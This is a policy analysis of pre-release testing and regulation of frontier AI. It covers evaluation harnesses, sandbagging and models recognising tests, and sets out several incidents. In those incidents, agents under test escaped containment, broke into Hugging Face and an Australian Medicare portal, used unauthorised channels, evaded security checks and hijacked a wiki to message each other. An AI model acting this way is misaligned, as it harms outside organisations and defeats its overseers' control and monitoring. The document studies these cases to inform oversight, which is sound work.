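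The share of the loss that is permanent matters just as much. Suppose a dangerous Alder would eventually cause $20 billion of damage. If the developer hosts it and switches it off once 5% of that damage is permanent, qL is $1 billion and neither the quick test nor the slow one is worthwhile. If the developer publishes the weights, q could be close to 1, and both tests are easily worthwhile. A compulsory test of the same model could therefore be justified before open release but not before a hosted launch.

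The developer might also release Alder to a tenth of its customers first. Suppose that this trial costs 10% of the benefit, that it reveals danger as often as the laboratory test, and that harm is proportional to the number of users. The trial group would suffer a tenth of the permanent loss before the company stopped, so the trial would be worthwhile if a full release risked a permanent loss above about $1,480 million. The assumption about users fails for some dangers, though, because one member of the trial group who used Alder to make a pathogen could do as much harm as anyone could after a full release.

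The calculation understates the value of testing in one way, because it assumes that a failed model is abandoned, when a developer would often repair it. A false alarm would then cause some delay, and catching a real danger could lead to a safe product.

### When part of the loss comes before release

The calculation so far assumes that Alder can do no harm until its release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why this assumption fits medicines better than AI. There is little risk that someone will seize and use a drug that has failed its trials, but the risk is greater for an unreleased model.

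Let h be the share of the permanent loss that comes before release, for example through theft or the developer's own use of the model. A release test can prevent only the remaining share, 1 − h, so the condition becomes

p(1 − m)(1 − h)qL > (1 − p)B[1 − (1 − f)(1 − d)]

The table shows how large the permanent loss must be before a release test is worthwhile.

| Share of benefit lost to delay (d) | No loss before release (h = 0) | Half the loss before release (h = 0.5) |
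|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3,850 million | $7,700 million |
| 0.1 | $1,330 million | $2,660 million |

Howard claims that development is harmless, which would make h zero. Anderljung and colleagues think h could be large, and if it were 1, a release test would prevent no harm. Judging which view is closer requires evidence about theft and internal use.

A high value of h is a reason to act earlier, but an earlier test might be less accurate. In the example with h at 0.5, a release test that misses 30% of dangerous models prevents 35% of the expected permanent loss. A test that came before all of the loss would do better if it missed fewer than 65% of dangerous models and caused no more delay or false alarms. That last condition is hard to meet, because a test before internal use also delays the developer's own work. A licence to train Alder would have to rely on a forecast, because there would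 be no model to test yet.

Some development rules avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to judge whether the model is safe. With h at 0.5 and a permanent loss of $3,850 million, the expected loss before release is $38.5 million. Halving that expected loss through better security and tighter internal controls would be worth about $19 million and would not reject any safe model. The case for such rules is therefore stronger than for a licence when h is high and tests are poor.

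### Deciding when nobody knows the odds

All these calculations start with a probability. Drug regulators can often estimate one because they know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials give them enough cases to work out how often those harms occur. Carpenter and Ezell write that nobody knows whether regulators can do the same for frontier AI.

A regulator can still calculate how high p must be to justify a test. If the permanent loss would be $10 billion and delay would halve the benefit, the slow release test is worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.8%, assuming no loss before release. The regulator then only has to judge whether p is above that figure.

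The two experts put the chance that Alder is dangerous at 0.1% and 10%. Both would want the slow test if the permanent loss could exceed about $78 billion, and neither would want it if the loss would be below about $700 million. For the quick test, the limits are about $27 billion and $240 million. The loss from a model that might help start a pandemic could exceed the upper limit, so the regulator could order the test without deciding which expert was right. The loss from a tool for sorting CVs would probably be below the lower limit.

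Between the limits, the regulator can make the decision depend less on p by speeding up the test, or by requiring the developer to host the model until people have more experience with it, which lowers q. Both measures have drawbacks, but they help across a wide range of estimates.

Planning only for the worst case is less useful. A regulator that considered only the possible loss would test every model and then ban every model, because a banned model can't cause loss through use. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this kind of rule. Imagining a catastrophe in an exercise doesn't by itself justify the strictest response, and regulators should also consider how people would react to the danger.

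Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, offer a more moderate way to guard against bad outcomes. In their model, a company learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Expansion can't be reversed, and the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. At each date, the regulator limits expansion to the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and it adjusts the limit as evidence arrives.

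This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows privately and however selfish it is within the model's limits. If the company has worrying private information and slows down voluntarily, society is at least as well off as if the regulator had chosen the pace. The policy is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Amodei's proposed waiting period is only a partial speed limit because it doesn't cap the improvement from one model to the next.

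Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company. But the regulator must still start with a probability that the technology is dangerous, and be able to measure and limit the technology's scale. Both are difficult with AI, so officials would have to choose the first limit largely by judgment and revise it often.

Rules can also be hard to reverse. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* compares regulation to an investment that people can't fully recover, and observes that governments rarely repeal rules. By the same reasoning as for the dam, a legislature that expects to learn more soon has a reason to delay a permanent testing requirement or give it an expiry date. Winter and Bullock's adjustable definitions would serve a similar purpose. Still, Congress could repeal a bad testing rule, even if slowly, whereas it could not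 recall Alder's weights after publication.

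## Whether tests can show what a model can do before release

A compulsory test is worth the delay only if it can detect dangerous models. In the calculation for Alder, the test missed 30% of them, but that figure was invented, and measuring the real one would be difficult. Evaluators would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous or safe, much as doctors check a new blood test on patients whose condition they know. Evaluators do have a growing record of how a model's results change when it is tested in different ways.

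### How an evaluation works

Some capability evaluations are exams. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wrote biology questions on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. AISI reports that frontier models have scored far higher.

To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, evaluators build a small computer network with no internet connection, choose a target inside it, such as an administrator's password, and tell the model to get it. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the network, returns the results, and controls how much the model can see of its own earlier work. The model keeps trying until it succeeds or uses up its allowance of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Evaluators repeat the test several times and report how often the model succeeded.

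Success in a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of lying. One lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but if it never lies, evaluators have learned only how it behaves in those hundred situations. Even if those situations were a fair sample of real use, a fault that appears in 1% of conversations would go undetected in all hundred tests about 37% of the time.

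### Why more computation and better software raise the score

Test results depend heavily on how many tokens a model may use. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, a private evaluation company, gave models far larger allowances than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold.

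AISI also found that each doubling of the allowance added roughly the same amount to the success rate, which would be about five percentage points in its example. If the price of tokens halved after Alder's release, an attacker with the same budget would gain about five points without any change to the model. A regulator therefore has to consider what attackers will be able to afford later, and for published weights that period has no end date.

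A low success rate is not very reassuring when failed attempts cost little. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts costs $200 per success. This calculation overstates the risk when a failed attempt would alert the victim, since most tests don't penalize setting off an alarm.

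AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length for the best models from about two hours to 14. The higher limit also made progress over the past year look about 60% steeper. A legislature that relied on tests with the lower limit would underestimate both the current danger and how fast it was growing.

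More computation doesn't improve scores on every test. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computation allowance. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that when scores stop rising, the model may have reached its limit or the test may have given it no way to use the extra computation. The paper recommends reporting scores across a range of computation allowances.

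The harness can matter even more than the allowance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced simple turn-based games with no instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring formula squares the ratio of human moves to the model's moves, so a model that takes 100 moves where a person takes ten gets 1%.

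In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, as its own products do. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar gap with the next model and now publishes results for both setups.

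| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of four tested | 0.37% | No score |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike, which is a good reason to use it for comparing models. But a regulator wants to know what somebody could do with the model, and the adapted setup is usually a better guide to that. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on its effort setting, and at least 96.7% on the adapted setup at every effort setting.

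Outsiders can make such improvements after a release. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 on the same games from 30.16% to 99.95% without retraining the model. A safety test that used only the plain harness would have missed most of the performance that customers could soon get from Opus 5 on this kind of task.

Harnesses can also make a model look better than it is. Researchers working with Duke University built one by hand for a game they already knew, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. Models also find shortcuts, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of what a model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of these records and found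 refusals and faulty tools as well as genuine failures, so some low scores had little to do with ability.

### How quickly tests go out of date

All four frontier models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it appeared in March, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, and points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. But a regulator who had used the March scores to predict what models would do by the end of the year would have badly underestimated them.

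AISI's tests of hacking ability have become outdated almost as fast. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

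AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network imitates a firm doing secret commercial research and has three separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks suspicious programs. The designers planted no route to the target, so a model had to find its own. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

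On 1 December AISI announced that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, a kind of original research that AISI had not previously seen models do during a test.

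The result may overstate the danger in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was watching for intruders. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. But a better harness, a bigger budget or a human partner might have produced stronger results, and AISI believes the models can do more than it has shown.

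Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, so the test can still measure further improvement. Evaluators need several tests of different difficulty because a test that every new model passes no longer shows differences between models.

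Models have outpaced AISI's forecasts as well as its networks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that rate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Regulators can't easily require the right test in advance when the specialists who write the tests keep underestimating the models.

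### A biology trial with a different result

In hacking tests, the model does the work itself, but a person who wants to make a virus has to handle cells and equipment. Measuring what a model knows about biology therefore isn't enough to tell how much it would help that person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

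Researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or showed them how to use the equipment.

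Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group got further in nearly every stage, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

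In the trial, models that beat experts in biology exams gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. People who think regulators exaggerate the danger can reasonably cite this result, but it doesn't show that AI help is negligible. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

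The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026, nearly six months after the trial ended. The trial's eight weeks in the laboratory were twice the twenty business days that the EU's Code recommends for outside evaluators. Repeating it before every launch would be slow and expensive. A government could instead run a trial every year on the best models on sale and use the results to judge how much weight to give the exams.

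### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that a model does its best in a test and would behave the same way outside it. Researchers have found that models tend to behave better when they show signs of recognising a test. Clues that reveal a test can be hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of the staff was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite measures to prevent this.

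A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI ran an exercise in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting it. Sandbagging matters most when a model fails, because a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have had too few tokens or a poor harness, refused the task, or hidden what it could do. Success is still good evidence of skill unless the model cheated.

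Tests of honesty are less reliable, as the triage tool showed. Evaluators embedded in the company have an advantage here because they can compare Alder's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the engineers' everyday work.

### Who tests, and whether they can stop a launch

Developers do most pre-release testing, often with help from private companies such as Irregular. Governments have also tested models by agreement. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a British government announcement.

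In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the United States require tests of the most capable models before release. CAISI would run the tests and recommend precautions, but it could not block a launch. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) calls the deadline the plan's weak point because the plan would offer the least protection when CAISI is busiest.

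Suppose a testing team spends twenty business days on each model, so it can test about twelve a year. If five developers each release a model every two months, an agency needs three teams to test all 30 models in a year. But if all five developers launch in the same month, as rivals often do, the three teams can test only three of the models, and the other two go on sale untested.

Hiring more testers is harder than paying for computers. Twelve typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, and the agency could run them at the same time and finish within days, but building the network took five months. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks that would not be enough for specialists, whom AI companies pay far more, or for secure computers for classified work. Most people with the right experience have worked for the companies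 whose models they would be testing, so Khan also wants rules on conflicts of interest.

Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension when it misses a deadline, but OpenAI has a point that developers shouldn't suffer because of an agency's staff shortage. Based on the earlier calculation for Alder, one possible compromise is to let a company offer the model as a hosted service to a limited number of customers after the deadline, but not publish the weights until the tests are complete.

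An agency that can't block a launch still produces useful information. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could be sued if it ignored a warning and people were harmed. Khan considers this reasonable for most harms but inadequate for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo.

Even if an agency could block a launch, as Anthropic proposes, test results would often be inconclusive, and the law would have to specify what happens then. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, weak tests make release more likely. In 2024 Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies to have to prove that the riskiest systems were safe enough, as drug makers do. Taken literally, that requirement could block every powerful model, since nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability.

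A more practical rule is to test safeguards for the level of capability that early tests cannot rule out, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, before the release, OpenAI said that early tests could not rule out its "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it strengthened its testing of safeguards to suit a model at that level. AISI's results in December supported the higher rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. By then the model had been available for at least two months. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have released the model with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

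This approach shifts the argument from what Alder can do to whether its safeguards work, and people can test safeguards by attacking them. The approach gives less protection when a model's weights are open. Anderljung and colleagues cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The developer of an open model would have to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which tests are worst at showing.

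Testing also carries a risk. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, so a testing agency needs strong containment as well as good tests.

### What people discover after release

Users find many things that testers miss because there are so many more users. Suppose that Alder does something strange once in every 100,000 conversations. A thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it, while a million conversations would produce it about ten times. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. CFG describes how two researchers later found that the model responded to certain odd words with nonsense. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined "distribute".

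Someone still has to notice the behaviour and report it. People like to publicise amusing faults, but criminals would keep quiet about useful ones. The developer of a hosted model can look for suspicious accounts, but Khan points out that a developer can't see what people do with published weights, so incident reporting largely misses open models. Lawmakers also have to define an incident. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 and four years later had still not settled which attacks must be reported.

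Monitoring hosted models could nevertheless give early warning about open ones. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month delay applied to the skills that GPT-6 Astra showed on Zero Energy, open models would have them between January and April 2027. Companies could use that time to repair their networks, but only if somebody discovered the danger quickly, and discovery can be slow. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered the benefit of step-by-step prompts.

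## Whether harm can come before release

Tests and user reports guard against harm that occurs after outsiders get access to a model. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that models their staff were still testing had broken into other organisations' computers. At least one was an OpenAI model that the company never intended to release.

People who want rules to start earlier describe three ways a model could do serious harm before release. An agent could act outside its task while the company tests it or uses it internally. A thief could copy the weights, or the methods used to produce them. A model could help build its successors so quickly that nobody has time to check them. Each of these would raise h, the share of the permanent loss that comes before release, which is zero in Howard's argument.

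### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models for internal use only. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how agents running on one of them got out of a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for answers elsewhere and shared what they found through channels they were not supposed to have.

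*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, from the technology site TNW, reports that they also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

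OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. European Commission officials later said that OpenAI had briefed them before its announcement, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

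A release rule would not have applied to a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Such rules could make these accidents more common, because they require the kind of test during which the intrusion happened. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as evaluators often do to measure a model's full capabilities. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. That is about one case per 47,000 runs, a low rate that still produces accidents when companies test on this scale.

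A simple development rule might have helped, such as a law requiring a company to stop any test in which a model reached a system it had no permission to use. The rule would have applied in late May and again on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, and nobody would have needed to forecast the model's abilities. It would still depend on staff passing on what they saw. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

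Stopping the test would also have left the cause in place. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, so part of the problem began before the test.

Some security specialists doubt that unreleased models are especially dangerous. In Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), Matt Suiche of the cybersecurity company Tolmo said that his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If Suiche is right, rules that cover only frontier laboratories would miss many systems that could do the same. But those laboratories, unlike most companies, run large numbers of agents with their safeguards turned down.

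### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began during an internal evaluation, when OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June.

The portal held aggregate figures on healthcare use and did not contain individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The agent saw some unpublished statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said three other government health websites might have been affected.

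*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the dates given in documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

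The government therefore went 83 days without notice of a breach that its own systems had missed. A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, during which OpenAI may not have known about the breach.

Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans one for 2027. It had a law against computer intrusion, and a task force is considering whether anyone committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thinks governments should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. The case supports relying on general laws rather than AI laws, because the ban on intrusion covered the conduct without anyone having foreseen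 AI agents. A prosecutor might still struggle to show who committed the crime, since OpenAI had only asked the agent to look something up.

### The September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In August, OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems.

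OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's changes. Frontier training now has no live internet access. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Models must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. The halt system would have helped in July only if someone had given the order. OpenAI acted only after an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face.

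These measures amount to development rules that one company wrote for itself. On 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was still in force, President Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed an accord that also covers monitoring during training, but it is voluntary too.

| Incident | Model's stage | Damage | When authorities learned | Rule that would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Mainly a research model never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol also took part | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories copied; OpenAI's own secrets exposed | European Commission: before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | Development rule on containment; the EU reporting duty is in dispute |
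| Medicare portal, June | Internal agent under evaluation, with reduced safeguards | Unpublished statistics and internal files read; no evidence of access to patient records | Australia: email on 10 September, 83 days after the breach | Criminal law on computer intrusion; development rule on containment |
| Research model, September | Research model inside OpenAI | Limited internet access; no outside damage established | Not established | Development rule on containment |

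All three cases come from OpenAI, perhaps partly because it has published so much. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed agents that got into outside systems. The cases show that h is above zero but not that it is large, since nobody died and most of the known damage was repairable.

Using a model internally can also prevent harm. In July, OpenAI staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited use. A law that kept staff from using a model until it had passed every test would have delayed this discovery, because the existing tests had missed the problem.

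### Who has to be told

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's guidelines, which the news site PPC Land (2025) reproduces, presume that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder's training took thirty times that amount.

However, a company owes these duties only once its model is on the European market, though they then cover its training too. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point, so if the company never sells Alder, the duties may never begin.

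Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion probably fell outside the reporting rules. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before launch. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report this intrusion but that future ones may not have to be reported. It helps their case that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the European market, the exclusion for unreleased models would not cover it.

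The Commission reads the law more broadly. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to one official, the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. If one of Alder's agents escaped from a test and broke into a hospital in Lyon, the official would expect a report, while Küsters would see no clear duty to make one. If the agent instead broke into a hospital in Sydney or into its developer's own servers, the Act might not apply even under the official's reading.

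That statement also leaves out staff's use of a model in their ordinary work. When Alder writes code for its developer every day, it is neither being tested nor on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for and against applying the Act to such use and treats the question as open.

Even for a model on the market, the law does not clearly define how serious an incident must be to require a report. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In another 2026 case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to each other. Nothing was stolen, so neither deadline obviously applied, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed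 a report, but the Commission would not say when. As of September, OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

A company can also report only the incidents it notices, and outside researchers found the wiki. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies did not always know what their agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

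The Commission has had the power to demand answers since August. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for Alder's developer would be $60 million, about what a six-week delay would cost it in the earlier example.

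California's SB 53 has the opposite weakness. It clearly covers internal use, and an incident report must state whether such use was involved, according to the text on CounselStack. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), so neither the Hugging Face nor the Medicare breach would qualify on that ground. A company must also report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls, if this increases catastrophic risk. Independent investigators found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had evaded automated security checks, so lawyers could dispute whether that provision applied.

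Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code, new guidance or a dedicated procedure to explain how companies should report incidents that happen before a launch. Aviation offers a precedent, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones. Such a reporting duty would suit an uncertain technology, since it depends on what a model has done rather than on a forecast. To cover the wiki and Medicare cases, it would have to apply whenever an agent entered a system without permission, even if no one could show damage.

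### Research that speeds itself up

A model that helps build its successors may never cause an incident itself. Suppose Alder's help cuts the time needed to develop the next model from six months to two. Evaluators then have a third of the time to study each generation, and any harm comes from a later model. A rule triggered by Alder's release would not apply if the company kept Alder for its own engineers.

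The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development conflicts. Amodei says AI's contribution to its own development has made progress much faster since the summer. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and investment.

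Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may describe different periods, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely. AI could also do a lot of the work without changing the overall pace much.

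Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to build a model, and AI makes it five times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the new total, as a share of the old one, is

0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.76

Development is then only about 1.3 times as fast. If AI also halved the time everything else takes, the total would fall to 0.41 of the original time, and development would be about 2.4 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of acceleration. A regulator would need to know how long experiments take, how much they depend on scarce chips, and how often people have to step in.

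Only the companies have figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, and they have reasons to present them selectively. A laboratory that wants investors may stress the speedup, and one that fears new limits may play it down. SB 53's confidential summaries would help only if a company counted faster research as a catastrophic risk from internal use.

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research would be hard to justify until somebody has measured how much those models add to research. If they add little, the wait would barely slow a company down, but it would also achieve little. If they add a lot, it would slow the company more but leave more time for safety work. Enforcement would cost the same in either case, so it might not be worth the money if the models add little.

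### Stolen weights

None of the incidents in the table is a known theft of weights. This is only modestly reassuring, because a thief would want to stay hidden and the law might not require the developer to report the theft. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Alder in March and used it secretly for a year, the Californian authorities might never receive an incident report.

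The law does require large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, as Brookings explains, but describing protections is easier than building them. In July OpenAI's own agents got administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems and found the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. An outside attacker with the same access would have been well placed to look for weights and training methods. OpenAI afterwards tightened control over its weights.

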